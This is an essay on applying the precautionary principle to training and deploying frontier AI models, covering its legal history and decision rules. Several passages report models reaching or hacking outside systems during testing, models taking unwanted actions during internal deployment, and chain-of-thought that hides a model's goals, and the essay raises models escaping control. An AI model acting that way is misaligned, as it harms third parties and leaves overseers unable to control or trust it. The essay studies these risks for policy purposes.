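# The precautionary principle and frontier AI: when to require proof of safety before training or deployment

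## The principle, and the stages of making a frontier model

The precautionary principle is a family of principles in law and public policy for acting against serious threats while scientists are still unsure about them. Milder versions allow a government to take protective measures without waiting for certainty. More demanding versions require the government to take those measures, or require whoever wants to carry on a potentially dangerous activity to show first that it is acceptably safe. Governments have applied the principle mostly to pollution, chemicals and food, but artificial intelligence now raises the same problem.

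Suppose a company plans to train an AI model with more computation than anyone has used before. Some experts fear the model could cause a catastrophe by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Others think this is far-fetched. Any estimate of the probability rests on personal judgement. A government could require the company to show that the training run is safe before it starts, allow the training but require proof that the finished model is safe before anyone uses it, or require nothing.

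Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced roughly this kind of decision in the autumn of 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces part of an essay about it by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better security and better alignment (how reliably a model does what its makers intend) than it could then offer, so it postponed the first phase of training by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic set both the standard and the delay itself. The precautionary principle bears on whether a government should be able to impose such a condition, and at what point in the making of a model.

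### Where the principle came from

The precautionary principle began as the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or "foresight principle". The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) traces it to the 1970s, when German scientists and policymakers were trying to deal with dying forests and suspected air pollution, and to the German Clean Air Act of 1974. Ordinary danger prevention already obliged the state to stop damage that was reasonably probable. *Precautionary principle* (2021), from Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, explains that precaution goes further and aims to keep such dangers from arising.

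The idea spread from Germany to international agreements on the North Sea in the 1980s, and then well beyond them. Bourguignon (2015) traced this history for the European Parliament in *The precautionary principle*. In Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments agreed that scientific uncertainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

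In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They called for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment and put the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, published their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998).

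### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

When people call the dangers of AI "uncertain", they may mean any of three states of knowledge. The European Environment Agency distinguished these with examples from its case studies, and the last column of the table below adds examples from AI.

| State of knowledge | Outcomes | Probabilities | Historical example | In a training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Known | Known | Asbestos and lung disease, since 1965 | Hardware failures, at a rate familiar from earlier runs |
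| Knightian uncertainty | Known | Unknown | Antibiotics in animal feed and resistance in humans, since 1969 | The model helps someone make a biological weapon |
| Ignorance | Unknown | Unknown | CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons, once common in aerosols) and the ozone layer, before 1974 | A capability that nobody has thought to test for |

The middle state is named after the economist Frank Knight, who insisted in 1921 that such uncertainty differs in kind from measurable risk. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, gives several reasons why probabilities may be impossible to estimate. The event may be new or unrepeatable, the parts of a system may interact in ways nobody can foresee, or too many factors may affect the result. A training run larger than any before it is new by definition, and the other two reasons plausibly apply too.

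Some people deny that the middle state exists. On a view that Sunstein describes as standard in economics, a person can always assign a subjective probability and use it to calculate. Sunstein rejects this view, using an example from the philosopher Jon Elster. A political scientist could be persuaded to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but it is doubtful that anyone would act on it. The same doubt applies to the probabilities that AI researchers give for a catastrophe. A regulator can treat a training run as a matter of risk, and weigh its expected costs against its expected benefits, only if those estimates are more meaningful than the one about Norway.

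Sunstein uses "bounded uncertainty" for cases between the two, where people know only that a probability lies within a range, such as between 10% and 20%. The narrower the range, the closer the case is to ordinary risk. There is no agreed narrow range for the probability of a catastrophe from AI.

The states can also change. Before 1959 nobody knew that asbestos caused mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and other organs. The European Environment Agency counts it as a known risk by 1965. But research can also increase uncertainty. When Canadian scientists added more biological data to a model of interacting fish species, its predictions became less stable. Likewise, a developer who learns more about an AI model may find more possible harms without getting a better idea of how likely any of them is.

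### Burden of proof and standard of proof

Two more terms come from the courtroom. The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how strong that evidence has to be. Public.Law's *standard of proof* includes an official Australian definition, under which a criminal case needs proof "beyond reasonable doubt" and a civil case is decided on "the balance of probabilities".

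Arguments about technology often confuse who must prove their case with how much proof they need, which hides how strict a rule is. If the developer must prove safety but any plausible argument is enough, most training runs will go ahead. A regulator that must prove danger can still stop many of them if any plausible sign is enough. German environmental law can adjust both the burden and the standard of proof. According to the Umweltbundesamt, the state can act on plausible or serious indications of a risk without being convinced that the risk is real, and whoever is causing the concern must then refute those indications.

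The European Environment Agency argued that how high to set the standard is a political choice, which should depend on the size of the possible harm, the benefits, the alternatives and the consequences of being wrong in either direction. Its example is the London cholera epidemic of 1854, when the physician John Snow recommended removing the handle from a water pump in Broad Street on evidence that fell well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Removing it would have deprived some residents of a convenient pump if Snow was wrong, but leaving it on would have led to more deaths if he was right. A frontier training run is harder to judge, because stopping it by mistake could also have serious consequences.

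The burden of proof also affects who looks for evidence, because a party that wins whenever the evidence is inconclusive has little reason to fund more research. During the British epidemic of BSE, or "mad cow disease", the government kept citing the absence of evidence of harm. Yet nobody surveyed how many infected cattle without symptoms were entering the food chain, and important experiments did not begin for years.

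### From plan to published weights

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) builds some precaution into its definition, which covers models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, whether or not anyone has found such capabilities yet. The definition uses "could" because many of the safety practices the paper proposes have to start before anyone knows what the model can do. How much anyone can know about a model depends on how far its development has progressed.

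During planning, the company decides how much computation, what data and what security to use. No model exists yet to cause harm, but a company that neglects security now may soon have a valuable model that it cannot protect. The evidence of danger at this stage is indirect. The company knows how much computation it plans to use, measured in operations (FLOP), and how its earlier models behaved. Anderljung and colleagues thought very heavy use of computation was a reasonable first sign that a model might be dangerous. They also warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, so a forecast based on earlier models may miss them.

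Pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, comes next. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast body of text and code. It stores what it learns in its weights, an enormous set of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so theft is the main danger at this stage. The security of the weights was one of Amodei's two main reasons for Anthropic's delay. A model that only predicts text ordinarily has no tools for acting on the world. Engineers can save copies partway through pretraining, but testing them reveals only some of what the finished model will be able to do.

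In reinforcement learning (RL), a later phase, the company gives the model tasks and rewards it for succeeding. Many of these tasks involve writing and running code or using other software, so a poorly isolated training environment can let the model reach outside systems. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced this problem in the summer of 2026. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused its largest planned RL run, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported.

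Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the procedure the company then adopted. Automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation. On a small scale, this puts the burden of proof on the case for continuing.

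By this stage developers can watch how the model performs tasks and read its chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem. Fortune also noted research, some of it by Anthropic's scientists, which found that this text does not always accurately reflect a model's goals.

Testing, which developers usually call evaluation, provides the first direct measurements of a finished or nearly finished model. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to measure both a model's dangerous capabilities and how well people can control it. But testing can itself cause harm. eWeek reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. Meta disclosed a similar case in August 2026, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on the website of US Rep. Lieu's office. A Meta model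 still in development hacked a third party's system over the internet because an independent testing company had misconfigured the set-up. A rule that takes effect only at release would have come too late to prevent either incident.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, before or without public release. Employees give it real work on real systems, often for much longer than a test lasts. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and staff saw new kinds of failure that the evaluations before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned. This is one company's account of one model, but it is evidence against treating good test results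 as conclusive.

In a limited release, the company gives selected customers access to the model, which makes misuse by outsiders possible. The company still holds the weights, so it can monitor the model's use and withdraw access. It also learns how outsiders try to get around the safeguards. General release brings many more users, and other firms build the model into their own products, some perhaps in safety-critical sectors. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that the risk can change even after general release, as people find new ways to enhance the model. They wanted developers to repeat their risk assessments when significant new information appears.

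Some developers also publish the weights. Anyone can then run the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. By then people may know a good deal about the model being released, but much less about how others will modify it. Theft of the weights has much the same effect without the developer choosing to release them, and it can happen as early as pretraining, before anyone has tested the finished model.

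Real projects are less orderly than this sequence. A company may send a model back for more training after a failed test, or use an early version internally while training continues.

Pretraining is the first phase of training, so "before training" means before pretraining begins. Anderljung and colleagues listed "pre-training risk assessments" among possible future standards, meaning assessments done before any training, but the phrase is easily misread as assessments of the pretraining phase. A rule that applies "after pretraining" may still apply to a model before RL, when it has yet to learn much of what makes it useful or dangerous. "Training run" is also ambiguous. The run that OpenAI paused was an RL run, so a law that requires evidence before a training run has to specify whether a new round of RL on an existing model counts.

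### Where a law could demand evidence

A legislature could attach a demand for evidence to any of these points:

- before a training run begins, when the evidence concerns the plan, the security and earlier models
- during the run, for instance at fixed amounts of computation or before RL starts
- before internal deployment
- before a limited or a general release
- before the developer publishes the weights
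- after release, when new information about the model comes to light

At the first two points, the developer must make a *showing before training*, which means presenting evidence that must be accepted before a run may begin or continue. *Certification after training* is approval of a finished model, based on tests of it, before anyone may use or release it. Companies' current compliance work mostly concerns the later points on the list. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with Californian and European Union rules in mind, applies its risk assessment to models the company has deployed externally and, for the risk that a model circumvents oversight, to some it has deployed internally. That scope does not include training runs that are still being planned.

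## Weak and strong readings of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle has no official text. MacLeod's *Unifying the Precautionary Principle* compares nine published versions. The mildest do little more than bar governments from using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, while the most severe would stop any activity whose possible harms people do not fully understand. A government could allow a planned training run under a mild version but would have to stop it under the most severe.

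### The parts of every version

The philosophers Per Sandin and Neil Manson compared many such formulations and found a common structure. Turner and Hartzell's *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004) describes it in Manson's terms. A *harm condition* specifies the feared damage, and a *knowledge condition* specifies how much must be known about the link between the activity and the damage. When both conditions are met, a *remedy* follows, which can range from research on alternatives to stopping the activity. Carter and Peterson's *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle* expresses this as a formula: if D (the damage) and E (the state of knowledge) meet the conditions, then R (the remedy).

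The table below lists the parts of eight versions of the principle. Most come from MacLeod's list, which includes wordings by the lawyers David Freestone, Ellen Hey and James Cameron and the researcher Anne Platt McGinn. Carter and Peterson quote the British version. The last comes from *We support the precautionary principle* (2001), a statement by the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation. Wingspread has two rows because its two main sentences prescribe different things.

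| Version | Harm | Knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Charter for Nature (1982) | Any potential adverse effect | Nobody fully understands the effects | The activity does not proceed |
| British government White Paper (1990) | Costlier damage later, or irreversible effects | "Good grounds" for expecting it | Prompt action, ideally at low cost |
| Rio Declaration (1992) | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Cost-effective measures, without delay on grounds of uncertainty |
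| Freestone and Hey (1996) | Any harm from pollution | Harm is possible | Whoever proposes the activity shows that it will do no harm |
| Wingspread, first sentence (1998) | Any harm to health or the environment | Scientists have not fully established some causes and effects | Unspecified "precautionary measures" |
| Wingspread, second sentence (1998) | As above | As above | The proponent bears the burden of proof |
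| Cameron (1999) | Environmental risk | Uncertain but not negligible | Regulators do something |
| McGinn (2000) | Unreasonable risk | Not specified | Advocates prove that the risks are not unreasonable |
| Sierra Club (2001) | Any harm to health or the environment | A potential threat is enough | The proponent shows the activity to be harmless |

Small changes in wording can change what the principle requires. The Sierra Club also repeated Rio's sentence about scientific certainty almost word for word, but left out "cost-effective", so nothing in its version limits how much anyone must spend. People can nearly always think of one more measure that would make the harm a little less likely, a problem Turner and Hartzell call "precautionary excess". Restoring "cost-effective" creates a different problem, because a regulator needs some understanding of what causes the harm to compare the cost-effectiveness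 of two measures, and the principle exists for cases where that understanding is missing.

The structure also leaves out whether the remedy is allowed or required, and who has to produce the evidence. Two versions of the principle can agree on the harm, the evidence and the remedy but differ on either point.

### The weak reading

On the weak reading, uncertainty about a harm is not a sufficient reason to postpone protective measures, so regulators may act despite it. The standard example is Principle 15 of the United Nations' Rio Declaration, which bars governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage from using scientific doubt as "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures".

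Turner and Hartzell point out that the weak reading demands very little. It disqualifies one argument for doing nothing, but anyone who does nothing for another reason, or gives no reason, still acts "in perfect conformity" with it. Critics therefore dismiss the weak reading as trivial, arguing that no reasonable person insists on complete certainty before taking precautions. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, describes this objection as one half of a standard dilemma. The other half is that more demanding readings contradict themselves.

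In AI policy, however, people do argue against regulation on the grounds that the risks are uncertain, which is the argument the weak reading excludes. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) gives two examples. When California was considering a bill on frontier models in 2024, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected that it would make developers engage in "speculative fiction" about machines running amok. The law professor John McGinnis argued that regulation aimed at existential risk should wait until regulators know more. The weak reading does not exclude McGinnis's other argument, that regulation would delay large and certain benefits.

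### The duty to act

Wingspread's first sentence is stronger than Rio. When an activity threatens health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken", even if some of the science is incomplete. Cameron's version differs more clearly from Rio because it describes "regulatory inaction" itself as unjustified.

Turner and Hartzell noticed that the Wingspread sentence, because it is in the passive voice, does not specify who must take the measures or who must pay for them. They also found four possible meanings of "precautionary measures": abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, reducing the amount of harm, and arranging in advance to repair the damage. For a frontier model, those might mean cancelling the training run, securing the weights, restricting who may use the model, and setting money aside to compensate victims. Any of these would arguably satisfy the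 sentence, so a duty to act does not by itself decide whether training goes ahead.

### The strong reading

The second sentence of the Wingspread Statement adds that the proponent of an activity "should bear the burden of proof". The strong reading combines this burden with a requirement to wait, so an activity that may cause serious harm must not go ahead until its proponent shows that it is acceptably safe. Without the requirement to wait, a developer could keep training while the argument continued, and the burden of proof would have no effect until somebody forced a decision.

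A duty to act does not imply this burden of proof. Turner and Hartzell note that Wingspread's first sentence does not imply it, and Howard, in *Eight Tenets of Precaution*, lists the two as separate tenets. MacLeod puts them on separate scales because restricting an activity is direct action against it, while shifting the burden of proof is indirect and may not lead to a restriction. For example, a legislature could cap the size of training runs but leave the burden of proof on those who want a lower cap. It could also shift the burden to developers and then restrict nothing because their evidence was good. MacLeod's scale for the burden of proof runs from versions like McGinn's, which tolerate reasonable risks, to versions like Freestone and Hey's, which tolerate none.

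SEHN's own explanation of the Wingspread statement is among the stricter readings. Under it, those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness" and answer for any damage. Some critics have taken such language to require absolute proof, which would halt progress. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* treats that as a common misconception. On its account, an activity's proponents must prove safety up to some threshold, whereas previously opponents had to prove harm up to some threshold. This is a good defense of any version with an adjustable threshold, and it shifts the debate to the standard of proof. It is less useful for defending the Sierra Club's version, which requires harmlessness.

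The vocabulary varies between authors. In Steel's account of the debate, the "strong interpretation" requires precaution against any plausible and serious environmental hazard. It imposes a duty to act but does not specify who must prove what.

### How precise the principle can be

Turner and Hartzell tried to make the Wingspread wording more precise, but each clarification raised a new problem. One problem was how to define "threat of harm". If the slightest indication is enough, every risky activity qualifies, and people's intuitions about harm have often been wrong. People long believed, for example, that forest fires always damaged the environment, which ecologists now deny. If regulators ask for preliminary evidence instead, they have to decide how much, and requiring more makes the principle apply to fewer of the uncertain cases it is meant for. A regulator would face the same problem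 with a training run, and would have to decide whether experts' worries are enough or whether an earlier model must first have shown something dangerous.

The two philosophers came to suspect that the principle is plausible only because it is vague. Vagueness does no harm in a slogan that unites people with shared concerns, but a moral principle or decision rule has to be precise enough to settle particular cases.

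Carter and Peterson add that the knowledge condition combines two quantities, the likelihood of the harm and the quality of the evidence for that likelihood. A regulator might be certain that one activity has a 0.3 chance of wiping out a species of salmon, and have only weak evidence that another has a 0.8 chance. It is not obvious which to restrict first. AI looks more like the second activity. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of the AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, but the survey did not measure how good their grounds were for thinking so.

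One way to make the principle more precise is to say that the worse the possible harm, the less evidence a regulator needs. Carter and Peterson see the attraction of this but ask whose view of the harm should count. An environmental regulator may consider the loss of a salmon species in Alaska grave, while a construction company that wants to build there considers it minor. The objection is much weaker for human extinction, since an AI developer's staff would die too. It still applies to lesser disasters, such as a wave of cyberattacks, which an AI company and the potential victims may rate very differently.

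The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Steel's procedure for adjusting the parts of the precautionary principle. The regulator first chooses a safety target and counts any failure to meet it as the harm. It then selects the least demanding knowledge condition under which the principle does not also recommend against its own remedy. Finally, it picks the least costly of the remaining remedies. This partly answers Turner and Hartzell, because it provides a way to make a vague principle precise. But the regulator still has to choose the safety target, and for a frontier model most of the disagreement would be about that choice.

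### Deciding, choosing and weighing evidence

Authors also disagree about what kind of rule the principle is. Steel distinguishes three possibilities: a *meta-rule*, which puts general constraints on how people make decisions; a *decision rule*, which selects among the available options; and an *epistemic rule*, which requires a high standard of evidence before anyone accepts a new technology as safe.

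Rio's wording is most naturally read as a meta-rule. It excludes an argument and, on some interpretations, any procedure that requires probabilities. Under that broader reading, a regulator that normally compares expected costs with expected benefits would need another procedure for a training run whose dangers nobody can quantify. The meta-rule would not determine whether to approve the run, so the regulator would also need a decision rule, such as maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

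An epistemic rule changes what regulators treat as established. Scientists usually try hardest to avoid false positives, which here means reporting a danger that does not exist. A precautionary regulator would rather accept some false positives than miss a real danger. Toxicologists already err in this direction, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, when they set a limit for people by dividing a dose that animals tolerate by a safety factor, usually 100. An AI regulator might similarly assume that determined attackers will get more out of a model than its testers did.

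Critics say that discounting evidence on one side will distort people's beliefs over time. The usual reply is that regulators only have to act on a cautious assumption, not believe it, until better information arrives. For example, a toxicologist who divides the safe dose for laboratory animals by 100 to set a limit for humans is not claiming that people are 100 times as sensitive.

### The principle in law

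The precautionary principle has its strongest legal footing in European Union law. Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes it a basis of the Union's environmental policy but does not define it. The court now called the General Court had already held, under an earlier treaty, that the principle is "broader in scope" than environmental policy and also covers public health and consumer safety.

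Druzin and colleagues collected rulings in which European judges applied the principle both as permission to act and as a duty to act. The Court of Justice has allowed authorities to restrict a product when studies of its risks are inconclusive, provided the restriction is objective and does not discriminate. In a 2016 case about electronic cigarettes, it held that the authorities had to act once they learned of serious scientific information about possible risks from a relatively new product. Under the European Commission's 2000 communication, such measures must be proportionate to the level of protection sought, but proportionality "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis". A regulator following this guidance could not reject a safety rule for AI merely because its monetary costs exceeded its measurable benefits.

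The principle has been less accepted in trade law. In 1998 the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) considered whether it affected the meaning of the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, in a dispute over a European ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The Appellate Body found that the principle, at least outside environmental law, "still awaits authoritative formulation". It also ruled that the principle does not by itself relieve a panel, the body that first hears a dispute, of its duty to interpret the treaty by the ordinary rules, so a government could not escape the agreement simply by citing precaution.

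Yet the agreement does let members adopt provisional measures when the scientific evidence is insufficient, and the same ruling accepted that responsible governments may rely in good faith on a minority opinion from qualified and respected scientists. Governments therefore have ample scope to act on the weak reading, but they cannot use a general precautionary principle to override the agreement's text.

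The argument for moving the burden of proof appears in a 1995 dissent at the International Court of Justice. New Zealand had asked the court to re-examine its 1974 case about French nuclear testing in the Pacific. The court refused by 12 votes to 3. *Request for an Examination of the Situation* records that the majority held that the earlier judgment concerned atmospheric tests, and France was now testing underground.

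Judge Christopher Weeramantry, one of the three dissenters, noted that New Zealand had supplied what material it could, but France held the information about its tests. He argued that environmental law cannot function without a principle to deal with this difficulty, and that the precautionary principle serves this purpose. It allowed the court to consider provisional protection until full scientific evidence refuted New Zealand's claim. He was stricter about radioactive waste entering the sea. Once someone shows that the danger exists on the face of the evidence, or is a reasonable possibility, "the burden shifts" to those who call the activity safe. France could have met that burden, and defeated the claim, with an environmental impact assessment confirming that the tests were safe.

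Weeramantry's view has not become law. In 2010, the same court ruled on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on their shared river. It said that a precautionary approach might help in interpreting the relevant treaty, but did not accept that this approach reverses the burden of proof.

### An international obligation to regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because of the risk of human extinction. Their argument has five premises:

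1. Many leading experts believe that AI could destroy humanity. Nobody can establish how likely this is or rule it out, so AI poses a threat of serious or irreversible damage.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and it extends beyond the environment to public health and dangerous technologies.
3. The principle obliges states to act, and does not merely justify them if they choose to.
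4. The benefits of AI do not cancel the obligation, because the law asks for cost-effective measures and not for a favourable cost-benefit analysis.
5. Under the right to life, states must protect people against grave threats, including uncertain ones and those that private companies create.

It follows, on their view, that states must assess the danger from AI and put laws in place against it.

The second premise is contested, as the paper's own footnotes show. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst confines the principle, in general international law, to the environment. A WTO panel found in 2006 that lawyers were still debating whether it was a principle of general international law, and that no international court had authoritatively said it was. The third premise has better support, but from a narrow field, the law of the sea. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the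 Law of the Sea required states to respond to "plausible indications of potential risks" from the activities of contractors they sponsor. In 2024 the tribunal also called for precaution over greenhouse gases that pollute the sea. No court has yet endorsed the analogy needed to apply these opinions to AI.

The fifth premise is more promising because it does not depend on the second. The UN Human Rights Committee interprets the right to life as protection against "reasonably foreseeable threats", and in a case against Australia it considered dangers from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities. But when the issue was police protection for particular people, it asked whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate" risk. The committee explicitly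 endorses precaution only for environmental threats. Experts disagree about whether extinction by AI is reasonably foreseeable.

Even if the whole argument succeeds, it does not settle what form regulation should take. Druzin and colleagues leave this open, and human rights law gives states some discretion over how to meet their duties. A state might comply by licensing training runs, by certifying finished models, or perhaps by adopting milder measures.

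### From private information to a reversed burden

In one passage, the three lawyers go beyond a duty to regulate. Citing Weeramantry, they call it logical to put the burden of proof on AI developers, who should "fully understand" the threat from their products before placing them on the market. They say states should not authorise a product until its developer has met that standard. They acknowledge that reversing the burden does not yet have enough international support to be settled law, so the case for it depends on the quality of their reasoning.

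Weeramantry shifted the burden of proof only after an initial showing that the danger was reasonably possible. Druzin and colleagues describe a version that drops this condition, so that a mere presumption of serious and irreversible damage is enough. Under Weeramantry's condition, a regulator would first have to point to some evidence, such as a worrying test result from an earlier model.

When a developer has information about its model that outsiders lack, a law can require it to hand over its test results and give inspectors access to the model. Both sides then have the same evidence, so if that evidence is still inconclusive, the earlier imbalance is no reason to decide against the developer.

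A better reason is that the burden of proof affects who looks for evidence, as in the BSE epidemic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri warns that if a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, the company may deliberately avoid finding out whether it is. Disclosure cannot reveal the results of tests that nobody ran, and a regulator could order only the tests it thought of. The encyclopedia also associates Arcuri with a compromise in which the two sides share the burden. Those who want to restrict an activity offer some evidence of serious harm, and its proponents supply certain information to gain approval.

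The strength of the argument from private information also depends on timing. Before training, the company has private information about its plans and earlier models, but only indirect evidence of what the new model will be able to do. Druzin and colleagues themselves say that nobody can predict an AI system's full capabilities when it is only a concept. Much of the ignorance is therefore shared at this stage, and the argument becomes stronger once a model exists that only its developer can examine.

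The two parts of their proposal are also hard to reconcile. They maintain that developers can address the risks effectively only at the design stage, yet they would place the check at the point of sale, which would leave training and internal deployment unchecked. Because no developer fully understands its current models, requiring full understanding would also keep every frontier model off the market. Requiring a threshold of acceptable safety instead would avoid that result and still keep the burden of proof on developers.

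### One training run under each reading

The earlier example was a company planning a training run larger than any before it, where nobody can assign a justified probability to the dangers. In the table, the activity in question is training.

| Reading | Permits | Requires | Forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (Rio) | The run; also government limits on it | Nothing from the company | Postponing cost-effective safeguards because the science is unsettled |
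| Duty to act (Wingspread, first sentence) | The run, with precautions | Some protective measure, such as better security | Going ahead with no precautions at all |
| Strong, with a threshold of acceptable safety | The run, once the regulator accepts the company's evidence | A showing that the risk is acceptably low | Starting before that showing |
| Strong, with proof of harmlessness (Sierra Club) | The run only if the company proves it harmless | Proof that nobody can realistically supply | In practice, the run |
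| Full understanding (World Charter for Nature) | Only runs whose effects people fully understand | No action beyond holding back | The run |
| Weeramantry's shifting burden | The run, until someone shows that the danger is reasonably possible | Evidence of safety from the company after that | Relying on the absence of proof of harm |
| Druzin and colleagues' duty to regulate | The run, if it complies with national law | Risk assessment and legislation by the state | A state leaving the danger unregulated |

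Steel's distinction gives a different set of answers. As a meta-rule, the principle would forbid the regulator to refuse safeguards merely because it had no probabilities, but would permit any verdict reached by an acceptable procedure. As a decision rule, it would determine whether to allow, delay or stop the run, depending on which rule was used and which outcomes the regulator listed. As an epistemic rule, it would require stronger evidence before the regulator accepted the plan as safe, so good results from a smaller model might not be enough.

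The strong reading's requirements also depend on what a legislature counts as the activity. If the activity is training, the company must show that it is safe before the training run begins. If the activity is release, the company may train the model and use it internally without showing anything, however high the standard of proof for release.

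## Deciding by the worst case

A regulator who agrees that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction still has to decide whether a particular training run may start. One approach is to treat the precautionary principle as a decision rule, usually maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin requires only a ranking of the possible outcomes, not their probabilities, so a regulator can apply it when nobody can say how likely a disaster is.

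The usual alternative is to maximise *expected value*. The regulator multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. The *Hurwicz rule* is a compromise that needs no probabilities. It gives a weight α to an option's worst outcome and 1 − α to its best, and ignores everything in between. The regulator sets α higher the more pessimistic it wants to be, and setting it at 1 gives maximin.

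### A worked example

Suppose a government can let a company train a model now, or require it to show first that training is safe. The model will turn out to be either controllable or uncontrollable. The table gives an invented value for each of the four possible outcomes.

| Option | Model proves controllable | Model proves uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|
| Train now | +100 | −1000 |
| Require a showing first | +70 | −10 |

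Requiring proof of safety leads to a loss of 30 in the good case because the benefits arrive late. In the bad case, the company cannot prove the model is safe and never trains it, so it loses only the effort it spent trying.

Maximin compares −1000 with −10 and requires the showing. To calculate expected value, call the probability of the bad case p:

- Train now: 100(1 − p) − 1000p = 100 − 1100p
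- Require a showing first: 70(1 − p) − 10p = 70 − 80p

Training is now the better option only if p is below 30/1020, or about 2.9%. The Hurwicz rule has the same cut-off, because both options do worst in the same case and α replaces p in the calculation. A regulator using that rule would allow training only if it gave the best case more than 33 times as much weight as the worst.

Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, built a similar weighting into what he called the *α-precautionary principle*. Officials identify the best and worst outcomes plausible enough to consider, then decide how optimistic to be in balancing the two. In Farber's climate change example, doing nothing could at worst cost $1,000 trillion, which he equated with the collapse of the world economy, and at best bring a benefit of $1 trillion. Even if α, the weight on the worst case, is only 0.01, doing nothing counts as a loss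 of about $9 trillion. For nanotechnology, the possible benefits were so large that the principle would probably not justify holding back research, though it would justify limiting public exposure until more was known.

Frontier AI combines a worst case like that of climate change with a best case at least as good as that of nanotechnology. If both gains in the example are ten times larger, so that training now could yield +1000 and requiring a showing +700, the cut-off rises from 2.9% to about 23%. Maximin still requires the showing, however large the gains.

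### When waiting can also end in disaster

In a third case, the company's model would be controllable, but a careless rival is close behind. If the government makes the company wait, the rival builds an uncontrollable system first.

| Option | Controllable, no rival | Uncontrollable | Controllable, careless rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train now | +100 | −1000 | +100 |
| Require a showing first | +70 | −10 | −1000 |

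Both options now have a worst outcome of −1000, so they tie under maximin. A small change to the value of the rival's disaster breaks the tie. At −999, maximin again favours requiring proof of safety, and at −1001 it favours training now. The Hurwicz rule favours training at every α below 1, because the worst outcomes are equal and training has the better best case. Neither rule's result depends on whether the rival is nearly certain or only remotely possible.

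Under expected value, the cut-off for p depends on the probability of the rival case. If that probability is 1%, the cut-off rises from 2.9% to about 4%, and if it is 10%, the cut-off rises to about 13%.

Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, identified four limits on maximin, all of which apply when a country has a rival in AI development. First, precaution has to be symmetrical, so a regulator that counts speculative dangers of training must also count speculative dangers of waiting. Sunstein's argument that precaution can forbid every option starts from the same point. Second, people must be able to compare the outcomes to tell which is worst, and officials may well disagree about whether an accident at home is worse than a hostile government gaining a powerful system. Third, maximin's recommendation depends on which scenarios count as possible, and Hansson found it difficult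 to draw that line in a principled way. Fourth, the recommendation depends on how people frame the decision, because caution in each local decision can add up to recklessness overall. For example, a country that delays every training run by its own companies might leave the most advanced work to less careful developers elsewhere.

A related rule, *minimax regret*, measures how far each outcome falls short of the best available in the same case, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the original example, it favours waiting for proof of safety, because the largest shortfall is 30 for waiting and 990 for training. When the rival is added, the largest shortfall for waiting rises to 1100, and the rule favours training.

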